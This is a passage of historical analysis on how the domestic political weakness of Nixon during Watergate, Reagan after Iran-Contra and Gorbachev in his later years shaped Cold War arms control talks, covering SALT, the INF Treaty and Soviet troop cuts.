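Nixon was no longer weak when he signed SALT I. He had been to China, he was popular, and he was heading for a landslide re-election. In the weeks before the Moscow summit, he mined Haiphong harbour in North Vietnam and told advisers he was willing to cancel the meeting. A president who badly needed the agreement would probably not have taken that risk.

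SALT I is therefore a poor example of a weak leader signing an agreement, although many of its terms date from a period when Nixon was weak. A study that used his approval rating in the month of signing would count the agreement as the work of a strong president, and would miss the tied Senate vote that had changed the administration's position three years earlier.

The ABM Treaty needed the approval of two thirds of the Senate, where Democrats held a ten-seat majority. It passed almost unanimously in August 1972. Many of its supporters had opposed the Safeguard missile defense program, so Nixon's lack of Senate control did not hurt the treaty.

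The Interim Agreement caused more trouble than the ABM Treaty, even though Nixon didn't submit it as a treaty and it needed only ordinary majorities in Congress. Senator Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democrat, attached an amendment calling for any future agreement to give the United States levels of strategic forces no lower than the Soviet Union's. The Jackson Amendment limited the terms that later negotiators could accept, and Congress adopted it while Nixon was politically strong. Watergate was therefore only part of the reason he had little room to negotiate in 1974.

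### How Moscow read Watergate

In June 1972 men working for Nixon's re-election campaign were caught breaking into the Democratic Party's headquarters at the Watergate building in Washington. The investigation into the White House cover-up became serious in 1973, just as Brezhnev was preparing to visit the United States. The Senate committee investigating Watergate postponed the testimony of John Dean, a former White House aide, for a week so that it would not coincide with the visit.

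Before Brezhnev's visit in June 1973, Kissinger told Nixon in a memorandum that there was no sign Brezhnev wanted to exploit Watergate. He wrote that in preparing the agreements the Soviets had "if anything, yielded on more points than we have". In his memoirs, however, he wrote that Watergate persuaded Soviet leaders that Nixon's problems were "terminal", which made them more willing to ignore adventures by friendly states, including the attack on Israel that October. The memorandum is better evidence of what Kissinger could see at the time, though he may have been trying to reassure the president.

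After a blunt conversation with their Soviet counterpart in November 1973, Nitze and Alexis Johnson, the chief American negotiator, concluded that Moscow would stall on SALT II, the next round of talks, as long as Watergate weighed on Nixon. In March 1974 Brezhnev brought up "all these attacks on him" during a discussion of missiles. Kissinger replied that he was rejecting the Soviet proposal on its merits, not because of domestic politics. In April the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, asked Kissinger about impeachment. A month later Brezhnev sent Nixon a message hinting that a successful summit might win him support.

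Nevertheless, the Soviets didn't try to postpone the summit. State Department historians think Moscow saw the attacks on Nixon as partly attacks on détente, the easing of tension between the two countries, and expected him to survive. They also say the Soviets stood to lose a 1972 trade agreement that provided for tariffs as low as those on other countries' goods. Congress was holding up the necessary law because Moscow restricted Jewish emigration. In Putnam's terms this was involuntary defection, and it gave Brezhnev a reason to help Nixon and a reason to doubt that he could deliver.

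The Soviets responded by separating the summit from the missile negotiations. They received Nixon warmly, which committed them to very little. A concession on MIRVs could have affected their forces for years, and they did not offer one.

### The gap over MIRVs

By 1974 the United States had been deploying MIRVs for several years and the Soviet Union was about to catch up. Kissinger wanted to extend the Interim Agreement, which allowed the Soviet Union more launchers, in return for a limit that left the United States with more MIRVed missiles. The table shows the main proposals that year.

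| Proposal | American MIRVed missiles | Soviet MIRVed missiles | Soviet missiles per 100 American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissinger, March | Five for every three Soviet | Three for every five American | 60 |
| Brezhnev's first reply, March | Equal numbers | Equal numbers | 100 |
| Brezhnev's second reply, March | 1,100 | 1,000 | 91 |
| United States, June | 1,150 | 750 | 65 |

Brezhnev had made a concession by accepting any inequality, but the two sides remained far apart. The figures include both land-based and sea-based missiles.

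Nixon also had to negotiate with his own government. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary since 1973, wrote to Jackson on 3 June in support of the senator's position that a new agreement should give both countries equal totals. Three days later Nixon called Schlesinger to the Oval Office. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1974), he complained about officials who sent him letters only to put their views on record, and said he wanted support. Schlesinger replied that he favoured an agreement on MIRVs and had been persuading the Joint Chiefs of Staff to accept one, but that a limit of 1,000 Soviet missiles would not be a constraint. He had told Kissinger to try for 360 to 450 land-based MIRVed missiles.

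Nixon insisted that he was "not seeking a deal for a deal's sake". He told Schlesinger that he would take the blame if the talks failed and that everyone would share the credit if they succeeded. In 1971 he had spent hours making sure that nobody else got any credit, but by 1974 he was offering Schlesinger a share of it in return for his support.

On the eve of the 1974 Moscow summit, James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, put forward a proposal even more favourable to the United States than those the Soviets had already rejected. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who as chief of naval operations sat on the Joint Chiefs, later wrote that he had wanted the talks deadlocked or postponed until the government could "talk rationally". Some officials feared that Nixon would make a rash concession to escape impeachment.

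Nitze resigned from the delegation in mid-June 1974 with a public statement blaming Watergate, but he had other reasons too. He had been losing arguments over SALT II for months. Earlier that year he had also been ready to take a senior Pentagon post, but the White House withdrew the offer at the request of the conservative senator Barry Goldwater. Kissinger concluded that the resignation left Nixon with "no domestic base for any significant agreement".

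Scandal was only one cause of the distrust. In 1971 Nixon and Kissinger had negotiated with Dobrynin without telling Rogers, Laird and Smith, and then spent much time preparing a cover story for them. State Department historians say that the fear of a rash agreement in 1974 rested partly on that secrecy. Officials were quick to suspect another secret deal because they had learned of the 1971 one after the fact.

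### Why Nixon didn't gamble

In June 1974 Nixon took to Moscow a proposal that the Soviets were unlikely to accept, and he did not abandon it. He did this even though he looks like an ideal candidate for "gambling for resurrection", or taking big risks to try to stay in office.

The rules of impeachment gave Nixon a reason to avoid a generous SALT deal. A president on trial needs only 34 senators to stay in office, about half the number that a treaty needs. Nixon's 34 would have come largely from conservatives, who were also the most suspicious of SALT. Liberals who favoured arms control could vote for his agreement and still vote to remove him. Suppose 38 senators were ready to acquit him, and a generous deal on MIRVs lost him six conservatives and won over one liberal. He would have had 33 votes, one too few to stay in office.

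The White House's retreat over Nitze suggests that it was trying not to offend conservatives. The threat of removal from office made Nixon more dependent on a hawkish minority, whereas before 1972 he had needed voters in the middle. A foreign policy success might have raised his approval rating without keeping him in office.

At the end of June Nixon and Brezhnev discussed missiles at Brezhnev's beach house at Oreanda, near Yalta. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, published in its documentary history of American foreign relations, shows how little common ground they had. Brezhnev calculated that 1,150 American MIRVed missiles would carry about 8,500 warheads, while 750 Soviet ones would carry 4,500, and said that if this was the last word there was no basis for an agreement. Kissinger answered that the Soviets would also have 1,630 single-warhead missiles, which raised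 their total to about 6,100 warheads.

Kissinger then tried to use the opposition at home as bargaining leverage. He said the American proposal already went far beyond the prevailing view in Washington and that the administration could not win approval for it without a bitter struggle. Brezhnev rejected this, saying, "You can't blame me for what Jackson's interpretations are." Kissinger's argument could work only if Moscow could accept the least that Washington would approve, and here no terms were acceptable to both governments.

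Threats of an American buildup didn't help either. Kissinger pointed out that without an agreement the United States could put MIRVs on another 500 missiles within two years. Nixon warned that failure would mean higher American spending in the November budget, but this was a weak threat because he might not be president in November and Congress had been reluctant to fund new strategic weapons for years. He also seemed less interested in the figures than in the result. He said that numbers that large were almost beyond comprehension and that "the fundamental thing is to reach an agreement".

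The next day, the talks moved on from MIRV limits. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 1 July records Kissinger offering Gromyko a slower schedule for the new Trident submarines, one a year instead of two, in exchange for a five-year extension of the Interim Agreement. That did not produce a deal either, and the two governments agreed only to explore a ten-year agreement.

### What Nixon and Brezhnev signed

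Nixon signed two arms control agreements in Moscow. One was a protocol to the ABM Treaty that cut each country's allowance from two sites to one. The 1972 treaty had let each side defend its capital and one missile field. Both sides gave up almost nothing by signing the protocol, because the Soviets did not want a second site and Congress refused to fund one for Washington, according to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*. Congress soon closed the remaining American site, in North Dakota.

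The other was the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Before the summit the Soviets had suggested a limit as high as 750 kilotons, so they moved much of the way towards the American position. Nixon's weakness evidently did not stop them from making concessions where their main forces were not at stake. But the Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990.

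Both agreements fit the idea that a weak leader can sign agreements that few people at home oppose or that won't come to a vote for some time. They also gave Nixon ceremonies and headlines, as we would expect if leaders used summits to divert attention from trouble at home. But Brezhnev had invited him a year earlier as part of a series of annual meetings, and Nixon delayed the trip by three days to visit the Middle East first. Neither fact suggests that he arranged the summit to escape the scandal, even if he was glad of it.

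Nixon's desire for a legacy is harder to test. He could not run again, and he spoke to Schlesinger about what the history books would say. But he had wanted to outdo Kennedy even when he still had an election to win, so concern for his reputation can't explain why he behaved differently in 1974. That concern may explain why he kept trying for a missile agreement after one could no longer help him in the Senate.

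A stronger president might have overruled Schlesinger and agreed with Brezhnev on a number between 750 and 1,000. That is the best argument that Watergate prevented an agreement, but it is not conclusive, because the SALT II talks had already reached a stalemate by the spring of 1973 and Jackson would have opposed such a compromise even if Nixon had been stronger.

Nixon resigned in August 1974. In November, the Soviets agreed with his successor, Gerald Ford, at Vladivostok on equal totals of missiles and bombers, as Jackson and the Pentagon had wanted, and dropped their demand to count American weapons based in Europe. State Department historians attribute the breakthrough partly to Kissinger's preparatory visit in October and partly to Soviet hopes for a good relationship with the new president. Brezhnev had been unwilling to make such large concessions to a president who might leave office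 within weeks.

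## Reagan and the INF Treaty after Iran-Contra

In February 1987, during the Iran-Contra scandal, Gorbachev dropped a condition that had blocked an agreement on intermediate-range missiles, and he and Reagan signed one that December. Brezhnev, by contrast, had held back from committing himself to Nixon during Watergate.

The Iran-Contra scandal could have helped bring about the INF Treaty by making Reagan need a success, removing advisers who opposed arms control, or persuading Moscow to move quickly. But it may have mattered little, because Reagan had wanted such a treaty for years.

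### From the zero option to the Senate vote

The treaty covered ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, which could hit targets across Europe but couldn't cross the Atlantic. The Soviet Union began deploying a new one, the SS-20, in the 1970s, and NATO planned to respond by basing American missiles in Western Europe. On 18 November 1981, before any American missiles had arrived, Reagan offered to cancel them if Moscow scrapped its own. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* recounts that, according to some officials, the designers of this "zero option" meant Moscow to reject it. Moscow did reject it, the American missiles arrived in late 1983, and Soviet negotiators walked out. They returned on 12 March 1985, according to *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1987), a staff history from the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

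At the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, Gorbachev would accept an INF agreement only as part of a package that also cut long-range weapons and restricted the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's research programme on shooting down nuclear missiles, partly from space. Reagan refused the restrictions, and the summit ended without an agreement. The table shows the later negotiations, which the National Security Archive (2019) has documented from both sides, alongside Reagan's fortunes at home.

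| Date | Arms control | Reagan at home |
|---|---|---|
| October 1986 | Reykjavik summit fails over missile defence | Approval at 63% |
| November–December 1986 | Reagan orders a study of scrapping all ballistic missiles | Republicans lose the Senate, the scandal breaks, approval falls to 47% |
| 26–28 February 1987 | Moscow separates INF from missile defence | A commission under former senator John Tower criticises Reagan's management |
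| 14 April 1987 | Gorbachev offers to scrap shorter-range missiles too | Senators urge Secretary of State Shultz not to visit Moscow, because of a spying case |
| June–September 1987 | NATO accepts the offer, and the two governments agree on a treaty in principle | Congress holds hearings on the scandal until August |
| October 1987 | Gorbachev first withholds, then proposes, a date for a summit | The stock market crashes, and the Senate rejects a Supreme Court nominee |
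| 8 December 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev sign | Approval reaches 58% |
| 27 May 1988 | The Senate approves the treaty by 93 to 5 | Less than eight months left in office |

Negotiations on the INF Treaty advanced through most of Reagan's worst year in office. The dates alone can't show whether the scandal helped the negotiations, slowed them or made no difference.

### What Reagan wanted before the scandal

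Reagan's records from before the scandal broke in November 1986 show a president more ambitious about arms control than his advisers, not one who thought of the zero option as propaganda. This suggests that the scandal did not create his interest in a treaty. Wilson, a State Department historian who compiles the official documents on the period, was at first sceptical that Reagan really wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, but became convinced after years of reading those documents (*Power and Peril in Reagan's Last Cold War Chapter*, 2025). Minutes from December 1984 already give the president's goal as the total elimination of nuclear weapons.

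In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons in three stages. Some of Reagan's advisers wanted to call this a publicity stunt, but Reagan wrote in his diary on 3 February that he had said no, and that the United States should say it shared the overall goal and wanted to work out the details. Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* quotes the diary and also Shultz, who told his arms control officials that the president thought abolition "a hell of a good idea". Most allies and much of the government opposed abolition. Reagan's reply to Gorbachev on 22 February took up only the INF part, so he was already pursuing the narrower agreement nine months before the Iran-Contra scandal broke.

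Much of the treaty was also in place early, after the Soviets stopped insisting at Reykjavik that British and French missiles count in the balance.

| Issue | Reykjavik, October 1986 | Treaty, December 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range missiles in Europe | None | None |
| Intermediate-range warheads elsewhere | 100 each | None |
| Shorter-range missiles (500 to 1,000 km) | Frozen, with further talks | None |
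| Link to missile defence | Moscow insists on it | Dropped |

Reagan's long-held wish explains why he was ready to sign, but not why Moscow refused a separate INF agreement in October 1986 and then offered one four months later.

The scandal may also have ended Reagan's larger aim of eliminating all ballistic missiles. On 3 November 1986, the day a Lebanese magazine first reported the arms sales to Iran, he told the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA to study eliminating them within ten years. The chiefs gave him their objections on 19 December. The head of the army said his modernisation programme would have to speed up, at an estimated cost of $180 billion. Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger doubted that Congress would pay for larger conventional forces and said, "We don't have the votes". In April 1987 Frank Carlucci, the new national security adviser, recommended that the study go no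 further until the Soviets moved.

Wilson doesn't know whether Iran-Contra made Reagan less able to overrule these doubts. The cost, British and French opposition, and a 1985 law on deficits would have been obstacles for any president. But in October 1986, with a Republican Senate and 63% approval, Reagan would have had a better chance of prevailing than he had that winter.

### Whether Reagan needed a success

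The best evidence that Reagan's advisers saw a treaty as part of his recovery dates from late February 1987, shortly before the Tower commission reported. Shultz met Reagan in the Oval Office while Carlucci took notes, which the State Department's Office of the Historian has published as *Notes of a Meeting*. Reagan asked whether there was going to be a summit. Shultz said that they needed to regain the initiative and suggested a presidential speech, partly to "Reassure Congress and Allies P. [the president] at work and thinking of future". He also wanted to entice the Soviets to finish agreements on INF and long-range weapons. He then turned to how Reagan should respond to the commission's report.

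Shultz clearly connected the scandal with arms control, but he had wanted agreements with Moscow before it broke, and it gave him a new argument for them. Other officials also kept working on the agreements through the worst weeks of the scandal. The Reagan Library's *Matlock Chron December 1986 (1/4)*, a file from the president's main Soviet specialist, Jack Matlock, lists strategy memos to Reagan and a paper on getting the Soviets to conclude agreements on INF and long-range weapons. In late 1986, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Reagan and his senior advisers also met to discuss how to reach both agreements without permanently limiting missile defence.

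If Reagan had badly needed a treaty, we would expect him to have made concessions to get one, and there is little sign that he did. When Carlucci sent him a CIA paper in March 1987, he wrote on it that they should take advantage of "this eagerness to put something over on us", according to the source notes in the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Union, October 1986–January 1989*. In April, Shultz went to Moscow without authority to accept an agreement that eliminated shorter-range missiles as well as intermediate-range ones. The instructions Reagan signed in May were in some respects tougher than his position at Reykjavik. They offered a promise not to leave the ABM Treaty for seven years, down from the ten he had been willing to accept.

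Autumn 1987 was a better test because Reagan was under more pressure. The stock market crashed on 19 October, and on 23 October the Senate rejected Robert Bork, his Supreme Court nominee. That same day, Gorbachev ended a long meeting with Shultz in Moscow without setting a summit date. Reagan could have secured a date by conceding on missile defence, but he did not. Within a week, Gorbachev wrote to propose holding the summit in the first ten days of December.

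This firmness is limited evidence about INF, because Reagan was protecting SDI. By October the Soviets were asking for little more on intermediate-range missiles, so nobody knows what he would have given up if they had asked for more. He could be flexible on those missiles, as when he overruled Weinberger in September, who wanted to keep some of them with non-nuclear warheads.

Signing the treaty brought Reagan a modest political gain. A Washington Post poll published a week later put his approval at 58%, up from 50% and the highest since the scandal broke. The eight-point rise was half the size of the drop Gallup had recorded a year earlier. The same poll found that 61% of Americans had a favourable impression of Reagan and 65% had one of Gorbachev.

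Reagan couldn't use those points to win another election, so his place in history may have mattered more. Shultz appealed to that legacy on 18 September, telling him that the Soviet Union could become "the China of your Administration", a comparison with Nixon's opening to Beijing. *Notes Prepared by the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Carlucci)* also records Reagan's reply that Gorbachev was the only Soviet leader who had not advocated global expansion. One exchange in abbreviated notes can't settle what moved Reagan, but his reply fits a leader who believed the Soviet Union was changing better than it fits a gambler.

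### New advisers

Several officials lost their jobs over the scandal, and some accounts of Reagan's last two years credit the pragmatists who replaced them. If these personnel changes explain the treaty, its opponents should have left before the Americans settled its terms, and the newcomers should have supported it more strongly.

The departures of senior officials only partly support the idea that Iran-Contra helped arms control by removing its opponents. John Poindexter, the national security adviser, resigned over the scandal in November 1986, but he had not been an obstacle to arms control. The National Security Archive, in its file on Reykjavik, counts his departure as a loss for arms control because his successor had no interest in the abolition of nuclear weapons that Reagan and Gorbachev had discussed. Howard Baker, a former Republican leader in the Senate, replaced Donald Regan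 as White House chief of staff on 27 February 1987. William Casey, the CIA director, left on 2 February, according to the Office of the Historian's list of officials, but because he was gravely ill.

That successor, Carlucci, was cautious. In August 1987, with the treaty nearly finished, he told defence reporters that the United States should "wait and see" whether Soviet reforms were genuine, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* (1987). Robert Gates, who ran the CIA while Casey was ill, was more sceptical still. Two weeks before the signing, he predicted that Gorbachev would accept only arms cuts that protected existing Soviet advantages, but the treaty Gorbachev was about to sign did the opposite. Baker and Vice President George H. W. Bush, however, encouraged Reagan to take the opportunity, according to the Office of the Historian's preface to the same volume.

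Weinberger, the most powerful hardliner, stayed until 23 November 1987, when negotiators had only details left to settle. After Reykjavik, Ikle, one of his senior officials, had urged him to change nothing, arguing in *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy (Ikle)* that the underlying trends favoured the United States if it remained steady. On 17 February 1987, Weinberger was still telling Reagan that negotiating over SDI would pull them "into the middle" and bring constraints, according to another set of the Office of the Historian's *Notes of a Meeting*. He kept winning that argument, and in September Reagan sided with him against any change on SDI or long-range weapons.

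Weinberger found it harder to oppose an INF agreement because the Pentagon had championed the zero option in 1981. Once Moscow accepted that option, hardliners could oppose the agreement only by attacking their own proposal.

The clearest change in personnel was that Shultz, who stayed in office, gained influence. He had opposed the arms sales to Iran, and the scandal discredited the White House staff who had carried them out behind his back. This left him with better access to Reagan and fewer rivals, which probably made decisions quicker from March 1987, though it didn't end the arguments. On 10 September, Reagan's advisers met in his Miami hotel and disagreed about how much inspection the treaty needed. According to Vaynman, they were still unsure whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate.

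### How Moscow read the scandal

If the Soviets saw an opening, their papers should mention Reagan's troubles and draw a conclusion about policy. The earliest known example mentions the troubles but draws no such conclusion. It is an assessment of the military and political situation that Vitalii Kataev, a senior arms-industry official on the Communist Party's central staff, wrote on 18 December 1986. Vaynman, who found it in Kataev's papers at the Hoover Institution, paraphrases it as describing Reagan's "serious position" at home. She also reports that Soviet advisers were weighing his falling popularity, the scandal and the Republican defeat in the midterms. She infers that Soviet leaders must have wondered whether the United States was now more serious about restraint, but acknowledges that precise accounts are scarce. On this evidence, Soviet officials noticed Reagan's weakness, but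 it isn't clear what they wanted to do about it.

When a group of prominent Americans visited Moscow in the first week of February 1987, Gorbachev first asked them whether Reagan was too weak to deal with. "Certainly not," said Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, because Congress would support any agreement that Reagan supported. Others said the scandal was a domestic affair. Gorbachev then asked how long Reagan would need to negotiate an agreement and when electoral politics would take over. The Americans told him that they would have to finish by September 1987, though Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, thought there was more time. Kirkpatrick later reported the conversation to Reagan, and Carlucci's record is in the Office of the Historian's *Notes of a Meeting*.

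These questions were about whether Reagan could deliver on an agreement. Vance's answer mattered because he was a Democrat and his party now controlled the Senate. Members of the group also told Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, that the talks would make no progress while Moscow insisted on negotiating everything as one package.

On 25 February Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, analysed the visit in a memorandum. He argued that the right wing was running the administration and that the scandal had weakened Reagan significantly. He wrote that the Soviet Union had to offer a major initiative to get any arms agreement before Reagan's term ended, and that the best one was to separate INF from the rest of the package. The Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, met the next day, and Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze,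 made very similar arguments. Gorbachev announced the separation on 28 February.

This is the strongest documentary link between Reagan's weakness and the treaty, but it bears more on when Moscow moved than on whether it would. On 8 October 1986, before Reykjavik and the scandal, Gorbachev had told the Politburo that "We have to make concessions on the medium-range missiles", because the arms race was overloading the Soviet economy. This quotation is second-hand, from National Review quoting the German magazine *Der Spiegel*. Savranskaya and Blanton add that Gorbachev's fear of SDI had faded by early 1987, after Soviet scientists persuaded him that the system was unlikely to work. He therefore had less reason to hold back an INF agreement to try to stop SDI.

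Yakovlev also wanted a bold announcement that week to limit the damage to the Soviet Union's image in Europe when it resumed nuclear testing on 26 February. He was also writing to persuade. Separating the package was a unilateral concession that Soviet generals saw as giving in to Reagan. An argument from American politics allowed Gorbachev to make that concession without admitting that Reagan had been right about missile defence. Savranskaya and Blanton consider this argument the one that convinced him, and they have published most of the documents on which they base that judgment, though the archives of the Soviet General Staff are still closed.

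A partner who doubts a leader's strength will usually wait or ask for more, as Brezhnev did with Nixon in 1974. But Gorbachev had reason to move quickly because he wanted a second, larger agreement, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which would halve long-range weapons. He hoped to sign it in 1988, while Reagan was still in office, and the INF agreement was a step toward it. Nixon could have been out of office within weeks, but Reagan had almost two years left, enough time for a treaty if Moscow started at once.

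There was little time to spare. Fifteen months passed between Gorbachev's announcement and the Senate's vote. If he had waited until Congress finished its hearings in August 1987 and the rest had taken equally long, the Senate would have voted in the first week of November 1988, within days of a presidential election. The treaty might still have passed, but SALT II was never ratified after its Senate vote was delayed.

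Reagan's weakness explains the Soviet concessions of April much less well. Shultz pressed Gorbachev to include the SS-23, a new missile called the Oka in Russian. Soviet officials said it could fly only 400 kilometres and so fell outside the treaty's limits. Gorbachev agreed to include it, and the Soviet Union later destroyed 239 of them. He also offered inspections more thorough than the Americans were prepared for. A Soviet leader exploiting a weak president would have asked for something in return. Two days later, Gorbachev complained to the Politburo that Shultz was interested only in extracting concessions. He made the concessions mainly because of his plans for the Soviet Union and for START.

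The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty and the United States destroyed 846. Even after the signing, some in Moscow doubted that Reagan was in charge. Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev wrote on 16 December 1987 that real power rested with Bush, Carlucci and the people around them. Gorbachev left that out of his report to the Politburo the next day and spoke very favourably of Reagan.

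### The revolt on the right

Reagan's most bitter opponents on the treaty were his own supporters. Howard Phillips, head of the Conservative Caucus, called him a useful idiot for Soviet propaganda, and newspaper advertisements compared him with Neville Chamberlain, who had appeased Hitler. Nixon, Kissinger and Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, made the more serious argument that the treaty would take American nuclear weapons out of Europe and leave the Soviet Union with its large advantage in tanks and troops.

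The conservatives' campaign failed partly because their objection applied to any treaty on these missiles, including the one Reagan had proposed in 1981, which few of them had opposed at the time. They also found it hard to portray Reagan as soft on communism after he had called the Soviet Union an evil empire and deployed the missiles he was now giving up. Goldfien considers this hawkish reputation crucial in winning Reagan support at home, and thinks Gorbachev understood its value. Bush made a similar point to Gorbachev in a limousine on 10 December 1987, at the end of the Washington summit. He warned that the coming election campaign would be unpleasant at times, and said that a Republican such as himself would be better able than a Democrat to get agreements with Moscow approved.

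The Republicans' loss of the Senate in November 1986 also made the treaty slightly easier to ratify. The midterms left the Democrats with 55 seats, and nearly all of them favoured the treaty. Its opponents therefore had to find the 34 votes needed to block it among 45 Republicans, about three quarters of the president's own party in the Senate. Before the midterms, when there were 53 Republicans, 34 votes would have been under two thirds.

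The White House still prepared carefully, and on 29 December Reagan signed a directive that set up teams to work for the Senate's approval. Gorbachev had a simpler task, because the Soviet parliament had never been known to reject a proposal from the party leadership, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Critics Scarce as Soviets Open INF 'Hearings'*. In February 1988 the parliament's foreign affairs commissions held televised hearings at which Shevardnadze and the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, defended the treaty against unnamed critics.

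The Democrats supported the treaty but set terms for their support. In May their leaders delayed the debate until Shultz and Shevardnadze had resolved a dispute about inspections. They also attached a condition that no president could later reinterpret the treaty against the understanding on which the Senate had approved it. The condition was a response to the administration's attempt to reinterpret the ABM Treaty to allow SDI tests. Reagan objected to the condition but accepted the resolution of ratification.

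Only four Republicans and one Democrat voted against the treaty on 27 May. A new American agency then sent inspectors to watch the Soviet missiles being destroyed. Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* covers their work from 1988 to 1991.

Reagan also tried to get START. "You've got to go for the gold," he told his advisers on 9 February 1988. But he would not accept the limits on missile defence that Gorbachev wanted. Carlucci, by then defence secretary, had told Akhromeyev in December that the Senate would never approve a treaty, however good, if people said it undermined SDI. Such a treaty would have needed the votes of many of the Republicans who had just accepted the INF Treaty, and they agreed with Reagan on missile defence. When Reagan went to Moscow at the end of May, he had only the INF Treaty to bring into force. Bush signed START in 1991, using a basic formula that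 Reagan's negotiators had agreed in December 1987.

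## Gorbachev: concessions from strength, then from weakness

Gorbachev signed START in Moscow on 31 July 1991, less than three weeks before his own defence minister joined a coup against him. In 1987 and 1988 he had overruled his generals on missiles, inspections and troop numbers, but by 1990 they were finding ways around him. His aims stayed much the same, so his record lets us compare one leader when he was politically strong and when he was weak.

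Comparing Gorbachev's early and late concessions doesn't isolate the effect of his political weakness, because the Soviet economy was struggling even when he was strong and was close to collapse by 1991. A weak economy gives a country reason to want fewer weapons whoever leads it. A leader who is losing control of the army may want the same cuts but be unable to make the army carry them out.

### Overruling the generals

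A small group of senior party officials chose Gorbachev as leader in March 1985, and the party elite could remove him, as it had removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. He began by replacing senior officials. In July 1985 he moved Andrei Gromyko, foreign minister since 1957, to a largely ceremonial post and gave the ministry to Shevardnadze. Goldfien recounts that Matlock told the White House this was a "brilliant tactical move" that put Gorbachev in direct charge of foreign policy.

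Gorbachev also used the army's own ideas for his purposes. His 1986 plan to abolish nuclear weapons came from Akhromeyev's General Staff, which had been working on it in secret since the previous spring. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, the drafters expected the Americans to refuse, but if they accepted, the Soviet advantage in conventional forces would count for more. Gorbachev took the plan seriously. Officers who had proposed scrapping every nuclear weapon could hardly object in principle to scrapping some, and Gorbachev's spokesman Andrei Grachev later said that adopting the plan "trapped" the military into supporting deep cuts.

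Soviet military leaders objected to losing the Oka, a new missile they were proud of. Gorbachev got his way in April 1987 by keeping them out of the room. Akhromeyev normally attended every meeting on these missiles, but he joined Gorbachev's talks with Shultz only after the concession, when the conversation had moved on to long-range weapons. Nobody told him what had happened. The next day's newspapers gave the impression that he had been there all along, and Shevardnadze later defended himself against critics by saying that Akhromeyev had been present, but the transcripts show that he arrived after the concession.

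The defence minister, Marshal Sergei Sokolov, called the concession a "state crime". A few weeks later a young West German, Mathias Rust, flew a Cessna through hundreds of miles of Soviet airspace and landed beside Red Square. Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov with Dmitri Yazov, whom he considered more loyal, and to remove other senior officers. He did not tell the Politburo about the Oka decision until 9 July. Officers who kept raising the issue faced threats of party discipline, and the military gave in about a week before the Washington summit.

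In March 1987 Moscow had also proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, which was more than the United States would accept on its own territory. The Soviet army therefore had to prepare to admit foreign officers to bases it had kept secret for decades.

Gorbachev faced plenty of opposition in 1987, but he could dismiss, bypass or threaten the people who opposed him.

### Why doves may do better in autocracies

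Goldfien's theory would explain part of this freedom. He argues that hawks should be better at making peace in democracies, because a hawk's credibility with the public matters most where voters can remove the leader. Where voters can't, doves should be better at it, because their eagerness to negotiate matters more.

Foreign governments should also prefer to deal with elected hawks and unelected doves. When Nixon visited Moscow as a private citizen in July 1986, he encouraged Gorbachev to settle with Reagan instead of waiting for a more dovish president. Reagan's side worried little about whether Gorbachev could win Soviet support for an agreement, and Goldfien finds no evidence that Reagan himself ever worried about it.

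He tests the theory on Reagan and Gorbachev and on Begin and Sadat. He classifies the leaders as hawks or doves by their beliefs before the negotiations began, so that the labels don't depend on the policies he wants to explain. The two cases differ in most other ways. Egypt and Israel were neighbours fighting over territory, and the superpowers were not. Egypt had been catching up with Israel, while the Soviet Union had been falling behind the United States. If the same pairing of leaders produced peace in both cases, those differences can't be the reason.

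Sadat behaved much as the theory predicts. Several foreign ministers and senior aides resigned over his peace policy, and he carried on as his own foreign minister. When students protested against his 1977 trip to Jerusalem, security men broke up the demonstrations. Begin, by contrast, had to persuade Israelis. His reputation helped, because many concluded that if even he accepted such concessions, there must be no alternative. Just before the Israeli parliament voted on the Camp David accords, 75% of the public supported them.

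Goldfien accepts that elites can constrain some dictators, such as Gorbachev, and that others, such as Sadat, ruled more personally. But he doesn't think this changes the result, because generals and Politburo members are too well informed to judge a deal by the leader's reputation.

This is a good argument about reputation, but the opposition remains. Sokolov was well informed about the Oka and still angry about losing it. Well-informed officers who stand to lose weapons, money and commands may be harder to overcome than voters, whatever they think of the leader's judgment. Sadat faced a similar danger, and soldiers assassinated him at a military parade in October 1981. His successor, Hosni Mubarak, kept the treaty.

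Two successes are also limited evidence. Both pair an elected hawk with an unelected dove, so they don't show how often such pairs fail or how other pairings fare. Goldfien proposes that researchers next examine all rivalries. The outcome he studies is better relations between rivals, which the superpowers had achieved by 1989, before Gorbachev began to lose control of the army.

### The cuts of December 1988

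On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops and ask for nothing in return. The cuts covered Eastern Europe and the Chinese border, according to the summary of *Address by Mikhail Gorbachev at the UN General Assembly Session (Excerpts)* (1988).

*Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen, 2021) explains that Akhromeyev and much of the Politburo opposed one-sided cuts. Gorbachev worked out the plan with a few advisers, then outlined it to the leadership without the numbers. He could probably do this because he had just strengthened his position in the party. An analysis in the Los Angeles Times (1988) suggested that the defeat of Yegor Ligachev, the leading conservative, in a September reshuffle had helped the Politburo override the military. Gorbachev was strong enough to impose the cuts but not to argue openly for the figures.

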